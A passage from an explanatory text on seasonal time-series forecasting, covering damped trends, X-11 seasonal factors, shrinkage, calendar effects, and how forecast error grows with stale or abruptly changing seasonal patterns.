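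Straight-line forecasts do worse than that on real series. Gardner and McKenzie compared Holt's method with the damped trend on 1,001 series, after removing seasonality where necessary. One step ahead, the average error was 8.7 percent for Holt's method and 8.3 percent for the damped trend. Eighteen steps ahead, the errors were 24.8 and 21.7 percent. Holt's linear trend often overshot. The median errors over all horizons were much closer, at 8.8 and 8.4 percent, so a good part of the gain came from avoiding very large errors on some series.

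Fitting the parameters to the data also usually produces damping. The damped trend becomes Holt's method at φ = 1 and simple smoothing or a random walk at other settings. Gardner and McKenzie (2011), in *Why the damped trend works*, fitted it to 3,003 deseasonalized series, and the best parameters damped the trend or drift in 84 percent of them. Starting the fit from a regression on the whole history instead of the first five observations lowered this to 70 percent and cut the share of series that kept the full damped trend from 43 to 28 percent. Average forecast error rose only from 13.5 to 13.8 percent. The method selected for a single series therefore seems to depend on how the fit is started, but this has little effect on average accuracy across thousands of series.

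### How errors leak between the parts

Any error in the seasonal estimates puts an opposite error into the adjusted series, and some of these errors cancel when the forecaster adds the trend and seasonal forecasts together. *Exponential smoothing* (Gardner, 2005) describes a 1998 result by Lawton for additive Holt-Winters smoothing, which updates level, slope and season together. If the seasonal effects drift away from a zero sum, the level is wrong by an offsetting amount and the forecast is unharmed. Subtracting 5 from every seasonal effect to restore the zero sum, without adding 5 to the level, would then bias the forecast.

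Leaks that differ between seasons do not cancel. Suppose the company wins a permanent contract worth 8 a quarter at the start of its third year, instead of receiving a one-off order. The moving average spreads the jump over several quarters, so the trend estimate is too high just before the contract and too low just after it. Classical decomposition puts part of this error into the seasonal effects, which come out as +11.5, −3.5, −12.5 and +4.5 instead of +10, −4, −12 and +6. The last seasonally adjusted value is then 134 − 4.5 = 129.5, although the true trend is 128.

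The drift formula makes this worse. The adjusted values rise from 96.5 to 129.5 over 11 quarters, so the formula estimates growth of 3 a quarter, when true growth is 2. Most of the excess comes from the jump, which the formula treats as growth spread over the 11 quarters, and the rest comes from the seasonal leak. Eight quarters ahead, the forecast is 158 and the correct figure is 150.

A change in the seasonal pattern can also look like a change in trend. Suppose some customers shift their purchases from the first quarter to the fourth, so the fourth-quarter effect rises from +6 to +10 and the first-quarter effect falls from +10 to +6. Fourth-quarter sales are 130, of which 120 is trend. The forecaster still subtracts the old effect of 6 and gets an adjusted value of 124. Holt's method with α = 0.5 and γ = 0.2 then raises the level to 122 and the slope from 2 to 2.4. Its trend forecast eight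 quarters ahead is now 5.2 too high, although the trend has not changed. The sales forecast for the next quarter is 6.4 too high, with 4 of that from the old seasonal effect and 2.4 from the error in the trend forecast. When that quarter's sales come in low, the method cuts the slope to 1.76, so the slope estimate now varies with the season.

### An experiment on removing the trend first

A forecaster can also remove the trend from the adjusted series before fitting a model, by differencing or detrending. Detrending means subtracting a fitted line, forecasting what is left and adding the line back. Both are meant to make the series stationary, so that its average and variance do not change over time. Textbooks often advise making a series stationary first. Malla and Hu (2026), in *Do stationarity transformations improve time series forecasts?*, tested whether doing so makes forecasts more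 accurate.

They simulated 18 kinds of series, each with 220 weekly observations, and repeated the design 13 times. They combined ten options for transforming the data (including leaving it alone) with five models and horizons of 4, 12 and 24 weeks, which produced 35,099 forecasts. The models were an autoregression, an ARIMA model, exponential smoothing, a structural model with a changing trend, and gradient-boosted trees (a machine learning method). They fitted every transformation to the training data only and reversed it before measuring the error. They then divided the average absolute error by the average one-week change in the training data.

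| Kind of series | No transformation | First differences | Linear detrending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary | 0.88 | 1.15 | 0.88 |
| Fixed trend plus noise | 2.79 | 2.08 | 1.95 |
| Random walk | 2.46 | 2.51 | 2.31 |
| Close to a random walk | 2.25 | 2.45 | 2.24 |
| Fixed seasonal pattern | 3.32 | 4.34 | 3.58 |
| All 18 kinds | 1.98 | 2.07 | 1.81 |

Differencing and detrending made the trend stationary to about the same degree, but series with a more stationary trend were hardly any easier to forecast. The two methods differed in what they left the model to predict. Differencing a straight line plus noise turns the noise $e_t$ into $e_t - e_{t-1}$, so every shock appears twice, with opposite signs. In one of the simulated series, neighboring values had a correlation of −0.43 after differencing and 0.06 after detrending. To turn differences back into levels, the forecast changes are added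 to the last observation, so the noise in that observation affects the forecast at every horizon unless the model predicts the reversal. Forecasts of the detrended series are added to the fitted line instead.

Malla and Hu write that differencing raised the error on series with a fixed trend, but in their breakdown it lowered the error from 2.79 to 2.08, a smaller reduction than detrending achieved. Much of the overall harm came from seasonal series. None of the five models had a seasonal term, and the last observation of an unadjusted series carries its seasonal effect into the whole forecast. Removing the seasonal component first reduces this problem. The averages also depend on which 18 kinds of series the experimenters chose to simulate.

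On nine real series, detrending did not lower the average error, which was 1.18 with no transformation, 1.20 with linear detrending and 1.46 with differencing. Eight of the series were weekly food sales at Walmart, with little trend or seasonality. The ninth, US airport passenger numbers, had strong annual seasonality and a recovery from the pandemic that no single straight line fits. On that series, differencing had a lower error (3.34) than no transformation (3.50) or linear detrending (3.66). In the simulations, choosing the transformation by its error on held-out data gave a lower error than any fixed rule, but on a single short series this method can pick the wrong transformation. Malla and Hu advise leaving short series untransformed.

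## Carrying the seasonal pattern forward

The trend forecast gives a level for each coming quarter, to which the forecaster must add a seasonal effect. Most people take that effect from last year. But "last year's pattern" can mean several numbers, which can differ widely after an unusual year.

### What forecasters copy

A forecaster can copy the raw detrended value, which is last year's observation minus the trend estimate for that date. This value contains the seasonal effect plus any irregular movement in that quarter. The forecast equation instead uses a seasonal estimate that a program has smoothed over several years. A forecaster can also skip the decomposition, forecast the change from a year earlier, and add that change to last year's observed value.

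Suppose again that a strike cut the company's third-quarter sales last year from 106 to 96, when the trend was 118. The trend forecast for the next third quarter is 126, and sales will be 114 if there isn't another strike.

| What the forecaster copies | Calculation | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Raw detrended value | 126 + (96 − 118) | 104 |
| Smoothed estimate, strike not caught as an outlier | 126 − 16.1 | 109.9 |
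| Smoothed estimate, strike caught as an outlier | 126 − 12 | 114 |
| Last year's sales plus the year-on-year change | 96 + 8 | 104 |

The 16.1 comes from X-11's 3×3 average, which lets in 11/27 of the strike's 10, or about 4.1. The raw value lets in all of it. So does the year-on-year method, and the two forecasts of 104 agree for a reason:

$$y_{T+h-m} + (\hat{\mu}_{T+h} - \hat{\mu}_{T+h-m}) = \hat{\mu}_{T+h} + (y_{T+h-m} - \hat{\mu}_{T+h-m})$$

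Adding the expected growth in the trend to last year's observation gives the same forecast as adding last year's raw detrended value to the trend forecast. Either way, the forecast includes last year's noise along with its seasonal effect, and that noise adds to the forecast's error variance.

The year-on-year method can also give a wrong forecast a year later. If third-quarter sales recover to 114, the year-on-year change is 18, although the trend has grown by only 8. A forecaster who projects the latest change would add 18 to the last fourth-quarter figure of 126 and get 144 instead of the correct 134. Averaging the last four year-on-year changes (8, 8, 8 and 18) lowers the forecast to 136.5.

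This method is attractive because it needs no trend estimate at the end of the series, where those estimates are weakest. A 12-month change is the sum of the last 12 monthly changes, so it removes a fixed seasonal pattern and turns a straight-line trend into a constant. Pollock's *Time Series and Forecasting* shows this with algebra and warns that if ordinary differencing has already made a series stationary, taking 12-month differences as well is unnecessary and can destroy features that the model ought to capture. The course notes *Seasonal Forecasts* show that the method becomes the seasonal naive forecast if the year-on-year changes are pure noise around zero.

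The one advantage of raw values is that they reflect a lasting change sooner. If customers have moved their purchases and the first-quarter effect has fallen from 10 to 6 for good, the raw value is 6 immediately, while the 3×3 average gives about 8.4 in the first year. But after one year nobody can tell a lasting change from the effect of a strike.

### The argument for repetition

Suppose each January's effect equals the previous January's plus an unpredictable random change that averages zero. Then the latest January estimate is the best forecast for next January and every January after that. This is true even if the seasonal pattern changes a lot from year to year, because the direction of the changes can't be predicted.

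Assuming that next year's seasonal pattern will match last year's is weaker than assuming that the pattern never changes, which is often false. The textbook chapter *Seasonal Models* uses monthly carbon dioxide readings from Alert, in the Canadian Arctic, which are higher in winter than in summer. A model with fixed monthly averages and a straight-line trend does not explain that series, or many others.

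Model-based adjustment, which derives the seasonal component from a seasonal ARIMA model of the whole series, gives a more formal version of the argument. In the usual form of that model, the sum of any 12 consecutive monthly seasonal effects depends only on the random shocks of those 12 months. Shocks after the forecast origin have an expected value of zero, so the forecast effects for months 1 to 12 must sum to zero, and so must those for months 2 to 13. Both sums include months 2 to 12, so the forecast effect for month 13 must equal the one for month 1. In the same way, the forecast effect for every later month equals the one 12 months earlier.

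In *Seasonal Adjustment to Facilitate Forecasting*, Bell and Sotiris credit Bell with making this point in 1995, and they relied on it in their own tests. The adjustment programs gave them one year of projected seasonal factors, and they reused those factors for horizons of 13 to 24 months.

The proof applies to repeating the first projected year, which may differ from the last estimated year. A 12-month window that spans the forecast origin includes some shocks that have already happened, so its seasonal values may not sum to zero. Copying the last estimated year is therefore an approximation under these models.

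How much the model relies on the latest year depends on a parameter, Θ, which usually lies between 0 and 1. For a series with no trend, next January's forecast is a weighted average of past Januaries. The latest has a weight of 1 − Θ, and each earlier one has Θ times the weight of the one after it. At Θ = 0, the forecast equals last January's value. If last January's value included a one-off movement of 10 units, the forecast would include 6 of them at Θ = 0.4 and 2 at Θ = 0.8. According to *seats*, an online guide to model-based adjustment, a low Θ lets the seasonal factors change rapidly, which makes revisions large, though they last only a few years.

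### Extrapolating the change

X-11 does not simply copy. SAS's *The YRAHEADOUT Option* (2025), the documentation for one version of the program, gives this formula for the seasonal factors one year ahead:

$$\hat{S}_t = \tfrac{1}{2}(3S_{t-12} - S_{t-24}) = S_{t-12} + \tfrac{1}{2}(S_{t-12} - S_{t-24})$$

The forecast for each seasonal factor is last year's value plus half of its change from the year before. If the company's first-quarter factor was 8 two years ago and 10 last year, the forecast is 11. Repeating the formula gives 11.5 the year after, then 11.75, approaching 12. This is a damped trend with φ = 0.5, applied to each season separately.

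The half-change rule adds half of the last yearly change to the latest seasonal effect, based on the assumption that seasonal changes tend to continue. If an effect rises by a steady 2 a year, copying last year's effect gives an error of 2, and the half-change rule gives an error of 1. If yearly changes are independent of one another, the last change doesn't help predict the next, and adding half of it raises the variance of the forecast error by a quarter even when the estimates are perfect. Real estimates are noisy, and the rule gives more weight to the newest data. With a 3×3 average, it raises the final year's weight in the forecast from 0.41 to about 0.48. If the outlier correction misses an irregular movement of 8 in that year, 3.9 of it enters the forecast instead of 3.3.

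Fritz and Xander, in *Estimating Seasonality In Time-Series Forecasting Models*, looked for something better than the half-change rule in Florida, where tourism had changed a good deal since 1960 and seasonal patterns were changing too. By 1981 the seasonal swings in visitors arriving by car had become much smaller, while those in air arrivals were still large. They tested their forecasts on a different series, the number of hotel and motel rooms occupied per night in Central Florida.

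Fritz and Xander fitted their models to monthly data for 1972–1979 and forecast the 12 months of 1980. Two of the forecasts used the same nonseasonal ARIMA model of the seasonally adjusted series and differed only in their seasonal factors. One used the factors projected by X-11, and the other used factors forecast by a second ARIMA model fitted to the past X-11 factors. Fritz and Xander also fitted a seasonal ARIMA model directly to the unadjusted data.

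| Forecast | RMSE | Average error | RMSE after removing the average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-11's projected factors | 1,349 | −326 | 1,309 |
| ARIMA forecasts of the factors | 1,304 | −99 | 1,301 |
| Seasonal ARIMA model | 1,565 | −133 | 1,559 |

The average month had about 30,900 rooms, so the smallest RMSE is about 4 percent of that. Fritz and Xander concluded that forecasting the factors is worthwhile, but their monthly errors support this less strongly than the overall errors do. The ARIMA factors lowered the forecast in 11 of the 12 months, by 0.7 percent over the year, which helped because the other forecast was too high on average. But seasonal factors should only redistribute a year's total. Once each method's average error is removed, the gap between the two shrinks from 45 rooms to 8. All three forecasts were about 3,000 rooms too low in September and more than 2,000 too high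 in October, so none of them picked up the largest departure from the usual pattern. The comparison also covers only one series in one year.

ARIMA_PLUS, the forecasting tool in Google's cloud database BigQuery, takes this idea further with a step that Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *ARIMA_PLUS*, call "forecasting by leaping". The system runs STL with a fairly short seasonal window, then splits the seasonal component into one series for each season, such as a Monday series and a Tuesday series for a weekly pattern in daily data. It extrapolates each one with a trend model, such as double exponential smoothing, and puts the results back in order.

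If the first-quarter effects of the last four years were 4, 6, 8 and 10, a trend model of this kind would forecast 12 for next year and 14 for the year after. Copying last year's effect gives 10 for both. Whether modelling the trend improves the forecast depends mostly on the number of cycles in the data. Three years of daily data contain about 156 Mondays, enough to estimate a slow rise in the Monday effect, but ten years of monthly data contain only ten Januaries. Cheng and colleagues are mainly concerned with weekly patterns, and give the examples of a Monday lift that grows over the years and one that is larger in winter than in summer.

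If separate models give each season its own smoothing parameters, the extrapolated effects need not sum to zero, so the forecaster has to normalize them or accept a small shift in the level. The hotel forecasts show that such a shift can be as large as the improvement the forecaster is seeking. Cheng and colleagues report that ARIMA_PLUS was more accurate than a range of statistical and neural network models across 42 public datasets, but they tested the whole system, so the result does not isolate the contribution of the leaping step.

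Instead of extrapolating the seasonal factors, a forecaster can extend the series with ARIMA forecasts and seasonally adjust the longer series, which also produces factors for the forecast year. SAS's *Effect of Backcast and Forecast Length* (2025) notes that X-11's 3×9 average needs five future values of each month before it can use centered weights.

### Shrinking noisy estimates

All of these methods use the estimated seasonal pattern at full size, but noise makes that pattern too large on average. In a series with no seasonality, the average January will still differ from the average June by chance, and a forecaster who copies such differences adds a false pattern to every forecast. When there is a real pattern, the variance of the estimated effects is roughly the variance of the true effects plus the variance of the estimation errors.

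Shrinkage corrects for this by pulling each effect toward zero (or each multiplicative factor toward one). A simple version multiplies the effects by

$$w = 1 - \frac{\text{variance of the estimation errors}}{\text{variance of the estimated effects}}$$

In the company's example with the one-off large order, the classical estimates were +13, −5, −13 and +5. Each was an average of two values, and the scatter within the pairs implies an error variance of about 2.75. The variance of the four estimates is about 129, so w is 0.98 and shrinkage barely changes them. If the estimates had been +3, −1, −3 and +1 with the same scatter, their variance would be 6.7 and w would be 0.59, so the forecaster would use +1.8, −0.6, −1.8 and +0.6.

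Two papers in the *International Journal of Forecasting* tested the idea on a large scale. Miller and Williams (2003), in *Shrinkage estimators of time series seasonal factors and their effect on forecasting*, applied two shrinkage methods to classical decomposition, aiming to help with short, noisy series and large numbers of series. In simulations, both methods were consistently more accurate than the unshrunk factors, sometimes by a wide margin. They also gave better forecasts for a set of monthly series from the M-competition, an early large-scale comparison of forecasting methods.

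Miller and Williams's *Damping seasonal factors* (2004) also tested shrinkage on the seasonal factors from X-12-ARIMA, then the Census Bureau's adjustment program. They simulated 90 sets of conditions, chosen to cover the variety of monthly series in the M3 competition. The program consistently overestimated the seasonal variation, by about as much as statistical theory predicts. Shrinkage cut the estimation error by up to 79 percent and never raised it by more than a trivial amount. The gains were largest where random variation was much larger than seasonal variation.

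On the 1,428 real monthly series from M3, the benefit was smaller. Shrinking the factors before forecasting cut the average percentage error by 1.4 to 4.9 percent of its size, depending on the horizon, so a 15 percent error would fall to between 14.3 and 14.8 percent. Forecasts improved for 59 to 65 percent of the series. For the other 35 to 41 percent, the ordinary factors did at least as well.

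Three Census Bureau statisticians, Findley, Wills and Monsell (2004), were less impressed in *Seasonal adjustment perspectives on "Damping seasonal factors"*. They dropped the M3 series that were not seasonal or whose seasonality was not multiplicative, which left about 500 of the 1,428, and judged the quality of the seasonal adjustment without testing forecasts. They distinguished global shrinkage, which pulls all the factors in by the same proportion, from local shrinkage, which can treat each season differently. Local shrinkage raised the share of series with an acceptable automatic adjustment from 40 to almost 50 percent. They saw no benefit from global shrinkage, which gave demonstrably wrong results for a few series.

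The two sets of findings are compatible. Roughly 900 of the M3 series fell outside the Census Bureau group's sample, and many of those presumably had little or no seasonality. On such series, shrinkage improves the forecast mostly by removing a false pattern. A forecaster who tests for seasonality first and drops the seasonal term where there is none would already get part of that gain. Armstrong, who organized the debate, objects to this either/or choice in *Damped Seasonality Factors*. He would rather judge how far to trust each series' seasonal factors. Seasonal factors help a great deal on some series. For 68 monthly economic series from the M-competition, seasonal adjustment cut the average percentage error over 18 months from 23.0 to 17.7.

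Shrinkage can have a target other than zero. Armstrong suggests shrinking a brand's seasonal factors toward those of its product class, which is most useful when the class has a much longer history than the brand. He and Fred Collopy had also tried setting the amount of damping from the length of the series and experts' expectations, which cut errors by more than 6 percent in a small pilot. Miller and Williams later found that using the length of the series alone gave no improvement, so Armstrong credits the experts for the gain. Adding shrinkage to existing software is a smaller problem. *Implementation issues on shrinkage estimators for seasonal factors within X-11 seasonal adjustment* (Ladiray and Quenneville, 2004) discusses how to rewrite shrinkage as a moving average, the only kind of operation X-11 uses for its seasonal factors.

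### Matching the right dates

The forecaster must know which past observation belongs to the same season. This is obvious in quarterly data but less so in daily data. A period of 365 days is 52 weeks and one day, so a 365-day lag pairs Saturday, December 5, 2026 with Friday, December 5, 2025. With this lag, a shop that sells 150 units on Saturdays and 100 on other days would forecast 100 for that Saturday and 150 for the Sunday after it.

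A 364-day lag matches weekdays but not calendar dates. It pairs Christmas Day 2026 with December 26, 2025, and moves last year's Christmas effect to December 24. The mismatch grows by one day in an ordinary year and two across a leap day, or five days in four years. The course notes *Harmonic predictors and multiple seasonality* explain more generally that when cycles vary slightly in length, seasonal smoothing models estimate their seasonal effects from the wrong past observations.

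The usual remedy is to estimate several patterns and look up the weekly effect by weekday and the annual effect by date. The daily procedure in *Seasonal Adjustment*, a guide to the EViews statistics package, has separate stages for the day of the week, holidays, the day of the month and the day of the year, and combines their results in the forecast.

Day-of-month effects require an adjustment for month length, which varies from 28 to 31 days. Accounting data often jump on the last day of the month, and no fixed lag always lands on that day. Cheng and colleagues interpolate each month onto a standard grid of 30 points, run STL on the grid, and interpolate the seasonal component back to the real dates. The last day of February and the last day of March then have the same position on the grid.

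The weekday problem also affects monthly data, though it is harder to see there. August 2026 has five Saturdays and August 2027 has four, so the same shop would sell 3,350 units in the first and 3,300 in the second even if its customers' habits did not change. The Census Bureau calls these trading-day effects and groups them with moving holidays such as Easter, Labor Day and Thanksgiving as predictable effects that are not strictly seasonal. Easter fell on April 5 in 2026 and falls on March 28 in 2027, so a chocolate maker who copies the 2026 pattern will forecast too little for March 2027 and too much for April.

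Forecasters who remove calendar effects before the decomposition therefore have to add back the effect for the target date. For this reason, SAS calculates next year's trading-day factors from the calendar and applies the half-change rule only to the seasonal factors.

ARIMA_PLUS removes holiday effects before it estimates seasonality. It blanks out the days around each holiday, interpolates what the values would have been without it, and takes the difference from the actual values as the holiday effect. Each day in the window has its own effect, so Black Friday and Thanksgiving Day can differ, and each effect is smoothed over the years. When two holidays fall on the same date, Cheng and colleagues do not add their effects, reasoning that people can take the same day off only once. If one holiday usually raises sales by 30 and the other by 20, the forecast uses 30.

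Weekly series, such as benefit claims, have a cycle of about 52.2 weeks. X-11 was designed for monthly and quarterly data, and according to JDemetra+'s *X11 decomposition*, weekly and daily data needed a version tailored to them. Under the international standard for numbering weeks, most years have 52 weeks and some have 53. Week 53 of 2026 starts on December 28, but 2025 had no week 53 to copy, and the previous one was in 2020. The extra week also shifts the numbering of the weeks after it. Week 1 of 2026 began on December 29, 2025 and included New Year's Day, while week 1 of 2027 begins on January 4. Copying by week number would therefore give the first full working week of January 2027 the seasonal effect of a holiday week.

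## How the error grows as the seasonal estimate ages

A forecaster who copies the seasonal effect from the right month or week can still be wrong, because the true effect may have changed since the last estimate. A simple model gives the size of this error and the number of past years to average.

### Drift, noise and age

Take a single season, such as January, and let t count years. Suppose again that the true effect $S_t$ follows a random walk, this time with yearly moves $\eta_t$ whose variance is $w^2$. Harvey (2006), in *Seasonality and unobserved components models*, credits this assumption to Harrison and Stevens, who introduced it in 1976. A close relative of it appears in *Bayesian Seasonal Adjustment for Survey Time Series* (2026), a method for monthly employment series. The forecaster sees only the detrended value $d_t$, which equals the true effect plus noise $e_t$ with variance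 $s^2$:

$$S_t = S_{t-1} + \eta_t, \qquad d_t = S_t + e_t$$

The forecaster averages the last n detrended values and uses the result as the effect k years after the latest one. With bars for averages over those n years, the error is

$$S_{T+k} - \bar{d} = (S_{T+k} - S_T) + (S_T - \bar{S}) - \bar{e}$$

The three parts depend on different random shocks, so their variances add:

$$\text{error variance} = kw^2 + \frac{s^2}{n} + w^2\,\frac{(n-1)(2n-1)}{6n}$$

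The term $kw^2$ is the error from drift since the last estimate, and it grows by $w^2$ each year. No choice of average can reduce it. The term $s^2/n$ is the error from noise, and it shrinks as the forecaster averages more years.

The last term is the variance added by including old years. With n = 3, the latest yearly move is missing from two of the three averaged values, so the average lacks 2/3 of it. The move before that is missing from one value, so the average lacks 1/3 of it. The added variance is therefore $w^2(4/9 + 1/9)$, or 5/9 of $w^2$. For a general n, the missing fractions run from 1/n to (n−1)/n, and their squares add up to the expression in the formula.

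Suppose $s^2$ = 100 and $w^2$ = 9, so that the noise is typically about 10 units and the yearly drift about 3. For next year's effect (k = 1), the variances are:

| Estimate | Drift | Noise | Age | Total | RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest year only | 9 | 100 | 0 | 109 | 10.4 |
| Average of 3 years | 9 | 33.3 | 5 | 47.3 | 6.9 |
| Average of 6 years | 9 | 16.7 | 13.8 | 39.4 | 6.3 |
| Average of 10 years | 9 | 10 | 25.7 | 44.7 | 6.7 |
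| Average of 20 years | 9 | 5 | 55.6 | 69.6 | 8.3 |
| Exponential smoothing, weight 0.26 | 9 | 14.8 | 11.0 | 34.8 | 5.9 |

Six years is the best length for a simple average. In general, the best length is roughly $n = \sqrt{3s^2/w^2}$, so it doubles when the noise variance quadruples. Any length from four to eight years does nearly as well, with a variance below 42. The best length does not depend on the horizon k.

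A simple average gives a six-year-old value as much weight as the newest one and then ignores the seventh. Exponential smoothing instead gives the latest January a weight of 0.26 and the earlier ones 0.19, 0.14, 0.11 and so on. John Muth showed in 1960 that this is the best linear forecast for a random walk observed with noise. According to QuantEcon's *Reverse Engineering a la Muth*, he was looking for a process that would justify Milton Friedman's rule for how consumers predict their income. Lang (1987), in *Herman Wold on Optimal Properties of Exponentially Weighed Forecasts*, points out that Wold's 1938 thesis already contained the result as a special case. With $q = w^2/s^2$, the best weight is

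$$\alpha = \frac{-q + \sqrt{q^2 + 4q}}{2}$$

Here q = 0.09, which gives α = 0.26. The error variance is $\alpha s^2 + kw^2$, or 25.8 + 9 = 34.8. In this simple case, the Θ of the model-based adjustment methods is 1 − α, or about 0.74.

The six-year average has a 13 percent higher variance than the best smoothing weight, but the gap shrinks to 3.4 percent when forecasting next January's sales, because the noise in those sales adds 100 to both variances. *Some properties of a simple moving average when applied to forecasting* (1999) found a typical gap of under 3 percent for this kind of model, which may be why studies comparing the two methods on real data were inconclusive.

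With the best smoothing weight, each extra year of delay adds 9 to the variance, which rises from 34.8 to 43.8 and then to 52.8. The increase is the same whether the forecaster is looking further ahead or has failed to update the estimate. When the noise in next January's own sales is included, with a variance of 100, the first extra year raises the variance of the sales forecast by about 7 percent. If the noise variance were 9, the same delay would raise the forecast variance by 38 percent, from 23.6 to 32.6. A stale estimate therefore does the most harm in series with a clear, changing pattern and little noise.

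### Choosing a length when nobody knows the drift

Choosing among X-11's seasonal averages involves the same trade-off. Wright (2019), in *Seasonal Adjustment of NIPA data*, simulated ten-year monthly series from a seasonal ARIMA model, with patterns ranging from fast-changing (Θ = 0.3) to nearly fixed (Θ = 0.9). He compared each average's seasonal estimates with the seasonal component that the true model implies. The table gives the RMSE for his middle setting of the model's other parameter.

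| Seasonal average | Θ = 0.3 | Θ = 0.6 | Θ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3×1 (three years) | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| 3×3 (five years) | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.30 |
| 3×5 (seven years) | 0.29 | 0.17 | 0.24 |
| 3×9 (eleven years) | 0.41 | 0.19 | 0.17 |
| One fixed pattern | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.11 |

The best average gets longer as the pattern gets more stable. Using a very short average for a stable pattern, or a very long one for a changing pattern, increases the error substantially. Bell (2019) notes in *Discussion of Talk by Jonathan Wright* that these figures leave out the error that even the best possible estimate would have. When he and his colleagues included it, they found that X-11's best average had a mean squared error only 1 to 9 percent above the optimum at the end of a long series, the part a forecaster uses. An average close in length to the best one had only slightly more error.

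Wright's main criticism is that X-11 tends to choose averages that are too short. The default rule picked the 3×3 or 3×5 average for 149 of 150 US payroll employment series. For 91 of the series, the 3×9 average or a single fixed pattern came closer to a model-based adjustment. Bell also found that the automatic choice is sometimes too short. A recession can distort a short average because a few unusual years make up most of the data.

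The seasonal effect can also drift faster in some months than in others. According to Foley's *Seasonal Adjustment of the Retail Sales Index*, Ireland's statistics office sets the length of the moving average for its retail sales index separately for each month, using a 3×1 average for June and a 3×5 for March, April, August and October.

In principle, a forecaster can estimate the drift from the detrended values. The variance of their one-year changes is $w^2 + 2s^2$, and that of their two-year changes is $2w^2 + 2s^2$, so the difference is $w^2$. In the example, the two variances are 209 and 218. With ten years of data, each estimate is uncertain by about 100, so a difference of 9 is too small to detect. Pooling all twelve months helps, but it requires assuming that they drift at the same speed.

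Fitting a smoothing weight to a short series has the same problem. Pritularga, Svetunkov and Kourentzes, in *Shrinkage Estimator for Exponential Smoothing Models*, warn that the fitted weights are often too large, which makes forecasts overreact to new data. They shrink the weights by penalizing large ones, rather than shrinking the seasonal effects themselves. On one nonseasonal series with 30 observations, the penalty cut the weight on new data from 0.47 to 0.19. The RMSE fell only from 5.57 to 5.49, but the average bias fell from 1.14 to 0.74. If the penalty shrinks a seasonal weight to zero, the seasonal pattern becomes fixed.

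### Why it helps to re-estimate between Januaries

Re-estimating the January effect in July can be useful even though there has been no new January. The estimate uses last January's detrended value, which depends on the trend in that month. In January, the forecaster could estimate that trend only from earlier data, but by July there are also six months of later data.

Suppose the company's permanent contract, worth 8 a quarter, starts in the first quarter after the three-year history ends. The trend jumps from 120 to 130 instead of rising to 122, and first-quarter sales are 140. A forecaster who extends the old trend to 122 gets a detrended value of 18, although the true seasonal effect is 10. Once second- and third-quarter sales of 128 and 122 are known, the 2×4 moving average centered on the first quarter is 127, and the detrended value falls to 13. The error drops from 8 to 3 before any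 new first-quarter data arrives. With X-11's 3×3 average, the error passed on to next year's first quarter falls from 3.3 to 1.2.

A better trend estimate at the end of the series usually reduces the error less than a whole new observation does. Suppose the weak estimate raises the noise variance of the newest detrended value from 100 to 150. With a smoothing weight of 0.26, removing the extra 50 lowers the forecast variance by $0.26^2 \times 50$, or about 3.4. Missing a whole year raises it by 9.

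Data for the other seasons also carry some information, because the effects have to sum to zero. If the second-quarter effect rises, the other three must together fall by the same amount. In Harvey's version of the random-walk model, the yearly moves of any two seasons have a correlation of −1/(m−1). This is −0.33 for quarterly data but only −0.09 for monthly data, so a forecaster learns little about January from a change in June.

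### When the pattern changes suddenly

The variance formula assumes that the model is correct. *How far ahead can an EWMA model be extrapolated?* (1994), on exponentially weighted moving averages, divides forecast error into unexplained noise, estimation error, and error that arises because the model is only an approximation. The last kind can be far larger than the other two when the seasonal pattern changes abruptly.

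The seasonal pattern of British car sales changed abruptly in 1999. The registration plate shows when a car was first registered, and for three decades the code changed each August 1. Buyers waited for the new plate, so August had more than a fifth of the year's registrations. In 1999 the government replaced the annual change with one every March and September. According to SMMT (2004), the industry's trade body, August registrations fell from 505,312 in 1998 to 74,444 in 1999. A forecaster who repeated the August 1998 figure would have predicted nearly seven times the actual number. By 2004, August typically had about 3 percent of the year's sales and September about 17 percent.

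The old seasonal pattern also failed before the new peak arrived. Thornton (2013) reports in *Removing Seasonality Under a Changing Regime* that registrations in January and February 1999 were 78 and 47 percent of those a year earlier, because buyers were waiting for the first March plate. Knowing that the rule was about to change would have helped forecasters more than any way of averaging past years.

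The seasonal estimate that works best for gradual drift can be among the worst after a jump. The table shows the error in the next three forecasts for a season once its first unusual value is in the data, with no outlier correction. It compares a permanent change of 20 in the seasonal effect with a one-off movement of 20, such as one caused by a strike.

| Estimate | Lasting change: year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | One-off: year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
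|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest value | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 3×3 average | 11.9 | 3.7 | 0 | 8.1 | 8.1 | 3.7 |
| Average of 6 years | 16.7 | 13.3 | 10 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| Smoothing, weight 0.26 | 14.8 | 11.0 | 8.2 | 5.2 | 3.8 | 2.8 |

Whether the average is long or short, its weights sum to one, so a one-off movement of 20 adds a total of 20 to later forecasts. A longer average spreads this over more years, which makes the squared errors smaller. Removing the unusual value before averaging is better. Otherwise the distortion can be large, as it was in US jobless claims after 2020.

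Outlier correction delays the response to a lasting change in the seasonal pattern, because it discards the first evidence of the new pattern. Thornton ran X-12-ARIMA and TRAMO-SEATS, a model-based program, on UK car registrations from 1970 to 2010. Both programs assigned much of the 1999 change in seasonal pattern to the irregular part, so the new pattern remained in the seasonally adjusted series for a while. They did far better when he split the data at January 1999 and adjusted each part separately. Splitting the data discards information about the trend across the break and requires several years of data on each side.

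A forecaster can instead keep one series and add terms that let only the seasonal effects change at a known date. Harvey did this for quarterly UK marriages. Until the end of 1968, couples could claim a tax allowance for the whole tax year in which they married. The tax year starts in April, so the rule encouraged weddings in the first calendar quarter. When it ended, first-quarter marriages fell and second-quarter marriages rose. Harvey's model with gradual drift had a standard error of 7.91 for forecasts one quarter ahead, and allowing a complete change of pattern in 1969 cut it to 5.66.

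The estimated standard deviation of the seasonal shocks also fell from 2.69 to 1.36. The original model had treated the jump as rapid drift in every year, so a forecaster using it would have given the newest data too much weight long after the jump.

Ireland had a similar break in 2013, when a new number plate in July added a second peak in car sales to the one in January. Before the statistics office modeled the break, its seasonally adjusted retail sales fell in June, jumped in July and fell again in August every year from 2015 to 2018. The office also tried splitting the series, but the results were more volatile than when it modeled the break. Foley wants at least one year of data after a break to confirm it, and ideally three, so a forecaster has to rely on judgment or similar cases elsewhere for the first forecasts after a change.

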